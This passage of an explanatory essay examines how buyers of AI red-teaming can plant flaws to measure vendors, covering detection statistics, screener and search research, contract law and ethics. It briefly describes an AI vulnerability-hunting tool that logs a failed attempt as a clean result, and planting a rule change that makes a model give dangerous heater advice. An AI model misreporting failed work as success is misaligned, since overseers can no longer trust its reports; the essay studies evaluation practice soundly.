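Even 32 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that find rates vary from sample to sample along a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this assumption for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a vendor finds three out of three flaws, the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the vendor is certain to find every flaw. A common correction for small samples raises the 32 to 38.

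### Why flaws in one engagement count for less

These calculations treat each flaw as a separate trial, but the flaws in one engagement share a team, a test plan and a set of tools. A tired junior tester is more likely to miss each of the three flaws, and a fault in the vendor's software can have the same effect. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes how an AI tool that hunts for software flaws might fail to reach the database an attack needs, then record the failed attempt as a clean result. The paper does not trace this fault to a particular tool, but a vendor whose tool had it could miss every planted flaw that involved the database.

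Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of flaws per engagement and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. The correlation is 0 if finding one flaw doesn't change the chance of finding the others, and 1 if the vendor always finds either all the flaws in an engagement or none. With three flaws per engagement and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so 30 flaws provide as much information as about 19 independent ones (30 ÷ 1.6). The 0.3 is an assumption, since there are no published measurements for red-teaming.

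A recent test of an AI auditor shows how much the correction can matter. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, audited each one three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It found 23 of the flaws in all three runs and missed the other in all three, so runs on the same model had a correlation of 1, and the 72 runs gave no more information than 24 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 80% to 99%, but counting all 72 runs as independent would have narrowed it to 88% to 99%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same mistake in ordinary AI evaluations, where several questions may concern one passage of text.

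How the buyer spreads the flaws therefore matters as much as how many it plants. At a correlation of 0.3:

| How the buyer plants 30 flaws | Design effect | Equivalent independent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 30 engagements with 1 flaw each | 1.0 | 30 |
| 10 engagements with 3 flaws each | 1.6 | 19 |
| 3 engagements with 10 flaws each | 3.7 | 8 |

Flaws planted in a single engagement can't give a buyer more information than 3.3 independent flaws (1 ÷ 0.3), no matter how many there are. The correction also lowers the earlier bound for three finds out of three from 37% to about 20% if all three flaws were in the same engagement. Comparing the 90% and 60% vendors would take about 51 flaws per vendor, or 17 engagements with three flaws each.

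### Pooling results over several years

Few buyers hire the same vendor 17 times in a year, so most would have to combine results over a longer period, during which the vendor may change. Suppose it finds 9 of 15 planted flaws, switches to a new attack model, and then finds 14 of 15. The pooled find rate is 23 out of 30, or 77%, which describes neither the old service nor the new one. The buyer also can't be sure that the new model helped, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the switch had no effect.

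A change of AI tools can easily make that much difference. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models attack the same deliberately weak system 100 times each, with the same instructions. The share of runs in which a model broke into everything ranged from 25% to 85%. Part of the spread came from an outage at one model's supplier, which cut short 39 of that model's 100 runs. An outage during an engagement could likewise make a good vendor miss several flaws at once.

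Staff changes are harder for the buyer to see, because the vendor may send different people without saying so. The target can change too. A retailer might test a simple chatbot one year and an agent that issues refunds the next, which is a different task. It can't keep the task constant by reusing old flaws, because human teams can't repeat this kind of exercise once they know the answer, as *AuditBench* (2026) notes. The buyer can at least record how long independent testers took to find each flaw, and compare results only for flaws of similar difficulty. It should also keep each engagement's result alongside the pooled figure, note the team, tools and target, and give more weight to recent results.

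### What airports needed to measure individual screeners

Airports plant enough false targets to show how many a precise measurement needs. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a planted image. Screeners know that images are planted but not when, so the system resembles an announced programme of planting flaws.

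Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million false images and 728 screeners. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Psychologists recommend at least 0.7 for judging groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. On average, a screener had to see 125 false images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

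These numbers don't transfer directly to red-teaming. If vendors differ more than trained screeners do, buyers will need fewer flaws to tell them apart. But no vendor is likely to face 214 planted flaws from one client, or even 125.

Buser and colleagues also found that reliability fell as screeners' scores improved. Once the average screener detected about 90% of the images, screeners' scores differed little. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) reported the same problem among 333 cabin baggage screeners. After seven months, scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33. For hold baggage, where the images were harder, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. A buyer who wants to compare vendors should therefore avoid planting flaws that nearly every vendor finds.

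The airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and dummy bombs, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who scored higher on the false images found more of these real objects, but their scores were higher than their find rates for the real objects. Some of the images looked artificial, and recognizing a test item as fake can inflate a find rate however large the sample is. A red-team vendor's find rate for planted flaws may similarly be more useful for judging whether the vendor is improving than for estimating the share of natural flaws it finds.

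A find rate also leaves out false alarms, so someone who flags everything will get a perfect score. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, some cabin screeners never raised an alarm when there was no false image, while one did so 19% of the time. Liu and Yang's auditor found nearly all the planted flaws, but of the problems it reported that could be checked, 60% failed the researchers' test, mostly because they were real but too small. To avoid rewarding a vendor just for writing the longest report, the retailer should count how many of each vendor's findings its own engineers can reproduce.

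### How often to plant flaws to deter careless work

A buyer can discourage careless work without measuring it precisely. Suppose a vendor can save an amount *s* on an engagement by doing less work. The engagement contains a planted flaw with probability *p*. Doing less work raises the chance of missing the flaw by *d*, and a miss costs the vendor *L*, mostly in lost future business. Cutting corners doesn't pay if:

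*p* × *L* × *d* ≥ *s*

Say the vendor saves $20,000 by cutting corners and loses $200,000 if the buyer catches a miss. A careful team misses the flaw 20% of the time and a careless one 60%, so *d* is 0.4. Then *p* must be at least 20,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.4), or 25%. (These numbers are invented.) Planting a flaw in one engagement out of four would be enough, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The vendor knows about the programme and believes the 25%.
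- The vendor can't tell which engagements contain a flaw. If its testers recognise a fifth of them in time to work harder, *p* has to rise to about 31%.
- The people who decide how hard to work also suffer the loss. A tester who is about to change jobs may not care whether the firm keeps a client.
- The buyer really does impose the loss after every miss.
- The vendor goes by average gains and losses. One that especially fears losing a large client would need less deterrence.

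The size of the client matters most. If the vendor would lose only $50,000, *p* is 100%, so the buyer would have to plant a flaw in every engagement. A small client probably can't deter a vendor this way.

The condition also leaves out the cost to honest vendors. A careful team still misses the flaw 20% of the time, so under these terms it would lose an average of 0.25 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $10,000 per engagement through bad luck, and would probably raise its price or turn down the work. The buyer can reduce this unfair loss by planting three flaws and acting only if the vendor misses at least two. If the results are independent, a careful team fails that test 10% of the time and a careless one 65%. The buyer then needs to plant flaws in only about 18% of engagements, and the careful team's average loss falls to about $3,800. The improvement would be smaller if the results were correlated.

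The threat of planted flaws can deter careless work as soon as the vendor believes it, but measuring the vendor's detection rate takes years. A retailer that buys four engagements a year and plants three flaws in one of them would need ten years to plant 30. The rate would also reflect how the vendor works when it expects to be checked, which may be better than its work for other clients.

### How planted flaws change the search

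Planting flaws may also change how testers search, and so affect which natural flaws they find. There is no direct evidence from red-teaming, but psychologists have studied similar effects in people searching for targets in pictures.

People tend to miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rarer, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to distinguish a target from its surroundings didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not clearly differ. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

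Planted targets can counteract this tendency by making people expect to find something. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T hidden among Ls, and the researchers scattered extra trials with a known target through the task. The students then found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms. But when they had to look for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they improved only at finding Ts. In a later experiment, one letter was planted four times as often as the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, but didn't inspect more of the picture. A retailer that always plants excessive data permissions may similarly teach its vendor to look for those, without making it any better at finding dangerous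 advice.

Planting more targets can also produce more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated cancer screening and openly planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both higher than when two people read each image, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in readers' ability to tell images with a target from images without one. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment.

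These effects probably matter most for well-defended AI systems, where almost every attack fails and testers may stop expecting success. The retailer's vendor found eight natural flaws, so its testers had good reason to keep looking even without planted ones.

A planted flaw could also make testers stop too soon. Radiologists have known for more than 50 years that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest explanation, that people stop looking, by hiding faint faces in pictures of forests. Untrained participants found a hard-to-see face 58% of the time when it was alone, but 48% of the time when the picture also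 had an obvious one. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 69% and 50%. When the untrained participants missed the hard face, they had searched for about 13 seconds if they had found an obvious one and about 16 seconds if there was no obvious one. Those who searched longer after a first find missed fewer faces.

A vendor with one dramatic finding may feel that its report is already good enough and spend the rest of its fixed hours, which can be days, polishing it. If that finding is a plant, it has taken time away from the search for real flaws. The retailer can reduce this risk by planting less dramatic flaws and spreading them across the scope. It can also check the logs to see whether testers tried fewer new attacks after finding a plant.

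### Which decisions the results can support

A single missed flaw is enough reason to talk to the vendor. That takes little effort, and the client may learn more from the logs than from the find rate, as the retailer did.

If a vendor misses two or three flaws out of three, the buyer should test it again with new flaws. A vendor that finds 90% of planted flaws would do this badly about 3% of the time if the results were independent, and about 7% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.3 (using the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for such data). With that correlation, it would fail two separate engagements about 0.5% of the time, compared with 15% for a vendor that finds 60%. This assumes that the same problem, such as an unfair flaw or a broken tool, didn't affect both tests.

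Two such failures justify changing vendors, even without proof of carelessness. Companies change suppliers for weaker reasons, such as a slightly lower price. But the replacement may be no better, so the buyer should test it the same way.

The results can't support a precise ranking. If a buyer gave five vendors three planted flaws each and ranked them by score, luck would decide much of the order. A few planted flaws also can't show how many natural ones remain. The retailer's vendor found one of two planted flaws and eight natural ones, which suggests that the agent had about 16 natural flaws and that eight are still there. But by the 5% standard used for the lower bounds, finding one of two is compatible with any find rate from 2.5% to 97.5%. Even if natural flaws were exactly as hard to find as planted ones, the agent could have had anywhere from 8 to more than 300 of them.

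## What contracts and the law allow

A buyer may break its own contract by testing a vendor this way, whatever the results. A company can mostly set up a copy of its own system as it likes, so the legal risk comes less from the planted flaw than from what the buyer tells the vendor about the system.

This is a general explanation of US and English law, not legal advice. The court cases concern things such as perfume, snacks and a warehouse, not security testing, so applying them to a red-team contract is an inference. US contract law also varies by state.

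### Silence, half-answers and lies

Suppose the appliance retailer's vendor, before signing, sends a questionnaire that asks about known weaknesses. The retailer could leave the question blank. It could write that last year's test found three problems, all since fixed, which is true but omits the two flaws it planted last week. Or it could write "none known", which is a lie.

Leaving the question blank is the safest of these options. *Culpable Silence* (1998) quotes Fabre-Magnan as writing that English law has traditionally been hostile to duties of disclosure. US courts usually start from the same position. In the Massachusetts case *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, the court objected that if silence alone were enough, every seller who kept quiet about a hidden defect would be liable.

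US courts have made exceptions, though. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kaloti Enterprises, Inc. v. Kellogg Sales Company* (2005) concerned a wholesaler, Kaloti, that bought Kellogg's snacks and resold them to large stores. Kellogg decided to sell to those stores directly, but its agent took one more order from Kaloti, for $124,000, without mentioning the change. The court ruled that Kaloti could sue if it proved its allegations. Under the court's test, a business has to disclose a fact if:

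- the fact is material to the deal
- the business knows that the other side is about to sign under a mistake about it
- only the business knows the fact, and the other side couldn't reasonably be expected to discover it
- the other side would reasonably expect to be told.

A red-team vendor can't expect its client to point out every weakness, because finding them is the job. It might reasonably expect the client to say if it has altered the target to test the vendor, which the vendor has no reliable way to find out. But the vendor still gets its normal fee for normal work, whereas Kaloti lost the customers it had bought the snacks for. A claim based on silence alone therefore looks weak, though a vendor could still try it. New York has a similar exception when one side's superior knowledge would make the deal "inherently unfair", according to the New York Appellate Digest's *“Special Facts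 Doctrine” as Applied to Fraud Allegations Explained*.

The Wisconsin court also lists active concealment as an exception, which matters when disguising a planted flaw. Making a risky change during a routine update probably still counts as silence, but forging a change-log entry to hide the date does not.

The partial answer about last year's test is riskier than leaving the question blank. The US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) distinguishes pure omissions from half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". The case applied a rule about selling securities that covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The distinction also matters in ordinary business. In New York, a partial or ambiguous statement can create a duty to disclose the rest, according to vLex's *Omissions Can Amount To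 Fraud*.

A buyer can easily mislead the vendor with a true but incomplete description of the target. If the retailer truthfully writes that the copy uses the same model as its live agent, it suggests that everything else is the same too. Adding that the instructions are the same would be false, because the retailer rewrote the rule about heaters. The retailer can accurately call the copy "a test environment prepared for this engagement" without claiming anything more.

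Writing "none known" would be a misrepresentation, which is a false statement of fact that leads someone to sign a contract. An English landlord made this mistake in *First Tower Trustees Ltd v CDS (Superstores International) Ltd*, as summarised by Diritto Bancario. It told a future tenant that it was unaware of any environmental problems with a warehouse, although it had learned of reports of asbestos before the lease was completed. The tenant recovered the cost of removing the asbestos and of renting another building in the meantime. *Make all reasonable enquiries* (2018), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls the case a cautionary tale for anyone who routinely answers "not as far as we are aware".

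Planting the flaws after answering the vendor's question doesn't protect the buyer either. The retailer might truthfully answer "none known" on Monday, plant the flaws on Wednesday and sign on Friday. In *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited* (2013), the English High Court pointed out that it may be dishonest to stay silent after learning that something you said has become false, if you know the other side is likely to rely on it.

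### Good faith after signing

A statement made after the contract is signed can't have persuaded the vendor to sign it. The vendor would instead have to complain about how the buyer carried out the contract, and the two countries' laws differ more on that.

In the US, the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, recognises a duty of good faith and fair dealing in performing every contract. A vendor could argue that a client who secretly plants flaws isn't dealing fairly. The client could reply that it gave the vendor all the access, time and payment it had promised. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

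English law has no such general duty, but courts sometimes imply one from the facts. Yam Seng had the right to sell Manchester United perfume in certain duty-free markets. Its supplier said it had told another distributor to raise the ordinary shop price in Singapore. It hadn't yet done so, and when it did, the distributor refused. The supplier still let Yam Seng believe the price was rising. The judge found this dishonest, and serious enough for Yam Seng to end the contract. He thought almost any contract would require honesty, and that an evasive answer could be dishonest in some circumstances. He considered a duty to volunteer information unlikely in a simple exchange but more plausible in a long relationship built on trust. A single two-week engagement looks like a simple exchange, but a three-year contract with quarterly tests is less clear.

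English judges have since been cautious about going further. In *Svella Connect v Virgin Media* (August 2026), the judge held that calling a contract "relational" isn't enough to imply a duty of good faith. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Svella Connect v Virgin Media*, the court must find a real gap in the agreement that needs filling. Peters & Peters, in *Mind the gap* (2026), note that English courts still reject most attempts to imply the duty into commercial contracts. An English vendor would therefore do better to point to a specific lie or broken promise than to complain of general unfairness.

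The hardest question for the buyer is whether it planted the excessive data permission a tester has just found, because saying yes ends the test and saying no is a lie. Replying that it is "something we're looking into" is the kind of evasion the High Court warned about. Unless the two sides have agreed on a standard reply, the buyer should tell the truth and accept that the test is over.

### Promises already in the contract

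A contract may require a customer to disclose known flaws even where the law does not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, the government scheme for approving penetration testers. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says that to get the full benefit of the service, customers "must" hand over their security documents and any current vulnerability assessment report. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), written for the testing firms, says only that customers are expected to do so. It also says the scoping meeting is expected to cover the parts of the system in which the customer has least confidence. A customer that leaves out the part where it has just planted a flaw only partly meets that expectation.

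A duty to hand over existing reports is a bigger problem for a buyer who withholds a known flaw than for one who plants a flaw, even though withholding involves less deception. The known flaw probably appears in an earlier scan, which the buyer would have to hold back or edit, while a planted flaw may appear only in the sealed note.

A broader promise would cover both lies and silence. Suppose the contract says, in wording invented for this example, "The client warrants that the information it provides is accurate and complete, and will disclose all vulnerabilities known to it." A lie would make the information inaccurate, silence could make it incomplete, and the client would have to disclose any flaw it had planted. A buyer that wants to run covert tests should refuse such a term and promise only to supply a fixed list of documents. It should do this in all its testing contracts, because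 a vendor that sees the usual promise missing from just one may guess that the buyer plans a covert test.

In *A guide for running an effective Penetration Testing programme*, written for the industry body CREST, Creasey (2017) advises putting any change to the target's configuration during testing through a change-management process that everyone involved follows. Planting a flaw halfway through the engagement would breach a contract term requiring this, so the retailer should finish its changes before the contract starts. Creasey also wants the people who run the target to have full knowledge of the tests. On a live system, that would conflict with the retailer's decision to tell only three people about the planted flaws.

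The contract also authorises the vendor to attack. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the PTES, a standard written by penetration testers, stresses that this authorisation covers only what the client has the right to offer. If the planted permission led from the retailer's order database into its payment company's systems, a tester who followed it could break computer-crime laws because of a flaw the client had created. A planted flaw must therefore lead only to systems the retailer controls.

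Some contracts let the client review the quality of the work. Such a clause helps the retailer ask for notes and logs, but it doesn't permit the retailer to lie to the vendor. The retailer also has to ask in time, because the NCSC standard requires a CHECK firm to erase its test data, or move it to a secure internal store, within a reasonable period after the customer confirms receiving the report.

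The industry has a precedent for testing a supplier without warning. Many companies pay an outside firm to watch their networks for attacks, and PTES allows a client not to notify this firm of a test meant to measure how fast it responds. But the firm must be told if the test touches equipment the firm owns. The precedent also covers only withholding notice, since the client doesn't give the firm false information about what it is guarding.

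### "You were paid in full"

If a vendor complains, the buyer will probably reply that the vendor sold a search, carried it out and received the full fee. This is a good defense against a claim for money. In New York, a fraud claim requires an injury. In England, the *Misrepresentation Act 1967* gives damages only to someone who suffered a loss because of the false statement. A vendor that worked the agreed 60 hours at the agreed price has lost little or nothing.

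If the retailer promised to disclose all known vulnerabilities and didn't, it broke the contract, even if it paid promptly. The damages might be tiny, but a serious enough dishonest breach could let the vendor end a long contract early, as Yam Seng did.

The retailer would also struggle to defend a lie as an honest mistake. Under the English Act, a party avoids damages if it proves that it believed its statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it. But the sealed note that protects the retailer in a dispute over marking would be the vendor's best evidence that the retailer knew about the flaws.

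The retailer can't rely on small print either. The landlord in the asbestos case had a clause in which the tenant accepted that it hadn't relied on anything the landlord said. Under the Act, a clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation works only if it is reasonable, and the Court of Appeal held that this one wasn't. The court said that if such clauses worked, answers to questions asked before a contract would be worthless.

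The vendor has a much stronger case if the planted flaw cost it extra work. Suppose a tester finds the data permission on a Friday evening and believes that customers' addresses are exposed. Three specialists spend the weekend tracing the problem, for a total of 30 hours at $250 an hour, or $7,500. PTES advises adding 20% to the estimated time to allow for interruptions, and gives the discovery of a serious flaw as an example. On a 60-hour job that is 12 hours, which leaves 18 hours, or $4,500, that nobody has agreed to pay for. (The hours and rate are invented.)

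The retailer created this emergency and could have ended it with one phone call on Friday night. It should make that call and pay for any extra hours already worked, even if the vendor would have done the same work for a natural flaw and a fixed price always carries this risk.

The vendor may also have warned other people. If the flaw seems to come from a component that several of its clients use, the vendor might report it to the component's maker or tell those clients to check their own systems. The confidentiality clause may prevent the vendor from naming the retailer, but a warning that doesn't name it could still send other companies looking for a fault they don't have. The retailer can reduce this risk by planting only flaws that clearly come from its own settings.

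Refusing to pay a vendor because it missed a planted flaw is harder to justify than taking future work elsewhere. Most testing contracts probably require the vendor to search competently, not to find a particular flaw. CHECK goes a little further by requiring firms to test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the scope. A vendor that never tried an obvious attack may therefore have broken its contract, but one that tried it and still missed the flaw probably hasn't.

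### Providers, customers and regulators

A covert test can also affect companies that never agreed to it. The retailer probably rents its computing from a cloud company and its language model from an AI company. PTES says that cloud providers must know about and agree to a penetration test, and that some have their own forms and procedures. A provider can approve the attacks without knowing that any flaw is planted. But the heater gap is a deliberate change that makes the model give dangerous advice, and the model's supplier may see that as misuse and suspend the account. The retailer should check both companies' terms and, if they restrict this kind of change, get written permission from someone at the company concerned who doesn't deal with the red-team vendor.

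Customers, insurers and investors may read the vendor's report to judge whether the retailer's agent is safe. Planted flaws make the report misleading in two ways. It lists a heater gap that the live agent never had, which could needlessly alarm a customer. It also omits the data permission, which is worse. If the retailer shows a business customer the report as proof of a thorough search without mentioning that the vendor missed the permission, it is telling a half-truth, and a customer who signs a contract after reading the report may have a claim against the retailer. In both countries, a professional can sometimes also be liable to outsiders it knew would rely on its report, so the vendor also has a reason to want the report corrected.

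The simplest solution is for the retailer to keep the original report private until it has told the vendor about the test. The vendor can then issue a corrected version that covers only natural flaws, and the retailer can separately tell readers how the vendor did on the planted ones. The retailer shouldn't make the corrections itself, because that would change the vendor's findings under the vendor's name.

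Planting a flaw requires more care when a regulator may see the results, because knowingly giving a regulator false information can be an offence. CHECK firms have to send the NCSC their reports on systems below the "secret" classification, which the NCSC uses to check the firms' work and to track weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure. The NCSC could count a planted flaw as a real one, or review a firm's work without knowing that the target had been altered. A public body that wants to plant a flaw in a CHECK engagement should tell the NCSC beforehand.

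### Results about named testers

A test of a firm can become a secret assessment of one worker, because the buyer often knows who did the work. Creasey recommends that the scope statement list the testers' names, skills and backgrounds, and CHECK reports must name their author and the team leader. The retailer may also be able to tell from its logs, minute by minute, which tester saw the data permission and moved on.

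In the EU and the UK, such a record is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its UK version. The retailer needs a lawful reason to collect it, should collect no more than it needs, and must normally tell the person what it is collecting and why. There are exceptions, but they may not cover a client who wants to compare suppliers. The UK's data protection regulator advises employers to monitor workers covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime. The retailer isn't the testers' employer, but it could cause the same harm if it gives the vendor a log that leads to someone's dismissal. The US has no single federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend more on the state.

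The retailer can avoid most of this by scoring the vendor as a firm rather than scoring its individual testers. It can give the testers numbered accounts, leave their names out of the sealed note and the marking, and delete the detailed logs once any dispute is over. The data still won't be fully anonymous, since the vendor knows who used each account. These steps hardly help with a one-person vendor, because any score for the firm also identifies how that person performed.

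### A clause for an announced programme

Most of these problems become smaller if the vendor agrees in advance that planted flaws may appear. The High Court accepted that parties can use express terms to change what good faith requires of them, though it could hardly imagine anyone agreeing to exclude honesty. The clause should therefore permit silence, but not lies. A lawyer would need to tighten the wording, but it could say:

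- The target of any engagement may contain flaws that the client has planted or known flaws that it hasn't disclosed. This applies despite any other promise by the client to disclose known issues or provide complete information.
- Each engagement has a 25% chance of containing such flaws. An outside lawyer makes the draw and holds a dated record of the flaws and the marking scheme.
- If the vendor asks whether a flaw is planted, the client will always decline to answer, whether it is or not. The client will make no false statements about the target.
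- The vendor will report every flaw, including any it believes is planted. It will call the client's emergency contact before warning anyone else or working outside the agreed hours.
- The client will tell the vendor about a planted flaw within 10 working days of receiving the final report, or immediately if the vendor makes such a call about it. The vendor will then correct its report.
- The client may use the results to decide on future work, but not to reduce the fee. It won't publish them, share them with other buyers or record them against named testers.
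- The vendor has 15 working days after disclosure to examine the record and the logs and contest the result. If the two sides can't agree, an independent tester they chose at the start will decide.
- The client will pay an agreed hourly rate for any extra work that a planted flaw causes.

If a vendor asks whether a flaw was planted, the client can give the standard refusal to answer. This doesn't mislead the vendor, because the vendor has agreed to it and gets the same reply about natural flaws.

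The 25% comes from the earlier example of how often a buyer would have to plant flaws to deter careless work. A separate draw for each engagement is better than a promise of one test a year. If the retailer buys four engagements a year and reveals a planted flaw in February, a vendor that knows the quota can relax until January. With separate draws, the vendor can't relax because every engagement has the same 25% chance of a planted flaw, but there is also a 32% chance (0.75<sup>4</sup>) that the retailer will plant nothing all year.

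The payment clause needs to cover urgent extra work without further paperwork, and could do so by approving the first 20 extra hours in advance. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard advises testers not to begin extra work until both sides have signed an order for it, but neither side is likely to wait for signatures while customers' addresses seem to be leaking.

The client should also point the clause out before the vendor signs. The High Court notes that under English law, a party relying on an onerous or unusual term must fairly bring it to the other side's notice, so the clause shouldn't be hidden in an appendix. The court also notes that when a contract lets one side make decisions that affect both, that side must make them honestly and not arbitrarily. A retailer that marked a vendor down for missing a flaw the retailer knew had stopped working would fail that standard, even if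 the contract had no appeal process.

Some vendors will take the clause as a sign of distrust. The judge in *Yam Seng* similarly said that contracts seldom mention honesty because asking for it in writing could damage the relationship. The retailer can make the clause less personal by including it in the standard terms it sends to all its vendors at the next renewal.

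## Whether it is wrong to deceive the vendor

A covert test can be legal and still be unfair to the people it deceives. Suppose the tester who saw another customer's name and town in the retailer's agent learns a month later that the retailer had planted the fault. The tester never agreed to be tested, spent working hours on an invented problem, and may now worry about losing their job over one miss. Nobody appears to have asked AI red-teamers how they would feel about this, so the nearest evidence comes from journal reviewers, Linux developers and fingerprint examiners.

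### What the vendor agreed to

The vendor agreed to look for weaknesses that could hurt the retailer's customers. The retailer used that agreement to assess the vendor's staff, which the vendor had never offered. If the retailer had asked, the vendor might have refused or charged more. Paying the vendor in full doesn't settle whether the deception was wrong, because a client can wrong people without costing them money. Similarly, a patient who gets excellent treatment still has reason to complain if the doctor secretly made it part of an experiment.

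The retailer could reply that the deception is small, since the vendor does the work it expected for the fee it expected, and clients may judge what they buy. Few people think a restaurant critic wrongs the chef by booking under a false name. But the critic only observes the service and doesn't tamper with the food to test the staff. Planting a flaw goes further, so it needs a better justification.

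The best justification for deceiving the vendor is that it serves the interests of the people who rely on the system. The retailer's customers give the agent their addresses and may follow its advice about heaters. They didn't choose the vendor and can't read its report, but they would suffer from a careless search. Because the vendor sells assurance about other people's safety, it has a weak claim to be exempt from checks.

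This justifies checking the vendor, but doing so secretly is justified only when the buyer would learn less from an open check. A buyer who wants to know what the vendor can do at its best can run a declared test, and so has no excuse for deception. The case for secrecy is stronger when the buyer wants to know how the vendor ordinarily works, because some drug laboratories did far worse on secret tests than on declared ones. The size of that gap for AI vendors is still a guess.

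### Reviewers who received spoiled papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers in much the same way. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Four groups knew they were in a study, while a fifth received the paper in the usual way without knowing. The 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average, and the groups' results did not differ significantly. With about 44 reports per group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

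Martyn's *Peer review*, an imaginary dialogue between Socrates and a journal editor, describes how the reviewers reacted. The editor admits that some were "rather prickly" on learning what the journal had done, and that a few felt tricked and wrote angry letters. Socrates suggests that they must have calmed down once they understood that the aim was to choose papers better. The editor answers, "I hope so." The dialogue is weaker evidence than a survey and gives no count of the letters, but Martyn helped run the study and had no obvious reason to invent complaints about it.

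Socrates also questions who is at fault. Hardly anyone is trained in reviewing papers, so the journal had asked untrained people to do a difficult job and then showed that they did it badly. A buyer who plants a flaw after ordering only 60 hours of testing for a system that needs 200 would deserve the same criticism.

Baxt and colleagues got a similar result in 1998 from reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who missed about two thirds of the ten major errors in an invented paper.

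Reviewers did not do much better in a more open study. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether short training helped reviewers for the BMJ. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. The reviewers had consented to take part and knew that the papers belonged to a study. Across the three papers, they spotted an average of only 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The papers differed from the one Godlee and colleagues used, so we can't tell how consent affected performance by comparing the two sets of results.

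The consent was also incomplete. Schroter and colleagues apparently didn't tell the reviewers about the errors, because some reviewers found the original articles through literature searches, realised that someone had added errors and looked harder for them. Others who found the originals assumed the papers must be good. The researchers mention no angry letters, perhaps because people who have agreed to join a study expect something odd.

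Asking for consent made the sample less typical. The researchers assessed 1,256 reviewers, but only 609 were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. If careless vendors similarly turn down contracts that mention planted flaws, a buyer will mostly test careful ones. That would distort a study of the market, but it would suit a buyer who only wants to avoid careless vendors.

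Researchers can sometimes justify deceiving people who have not consented. In *Stress testing journals*, Cobey, Rice and colleagues (2020) submitted an article that had already appeared in *Nature* to 602 other journals and falsely said it was new. The editors had not agreed to take part, but a research ethics board had approved the deception beforehand. About a month after the last submission, the researchers wrote to every journal to explain the study and withdraw the submission. They had removed the co-authors' names from the submitted article so that only the lead researcher risked embarrassment.

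A company that buys red-teaming has no ethics board, but it can copy the safeguards. Someone with no stake in the result can approve the plan, and the company can tell the vendor about the planted flaws within weeks. The lawyer who holds the retailer's sealed note is a poor choice to approve the plan, because a lawyer's duty is to the client. An experienced tester from another firm would be more likely to notice what is unfair to the vendor.

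### The flawed Linux patches

The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" project went badly wrong without such safeguards. In August 2020 its researchers used false identities to send patches (small code changes) to the Linux kernel's developers, according to a timeline quoted by the developer Machek (2021) on the kernel's mailing list. The patches looked like repairs, but the researchers had designed them to introduce a type of bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. They wanted to show that such flaws could get past code reviewers. The university later said that there were four patches and that one turned out to be valid.

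The dispute began eight months later, in April 2021, when a member of the same university sent another faulty patch and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, took it for part of the same experiment. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that Kroah-Hartman wrote that "our community does not appreciate being experimented on". He listed 190 of the university's earlier changes to reverse and found 68 more that needed checking by hand. He also told maintainers, the developers in charge of each part of the kernel, to reject anything from the university's addresses unless the sender could prove it was a real fix. The university suspended the research and promised an investigation.

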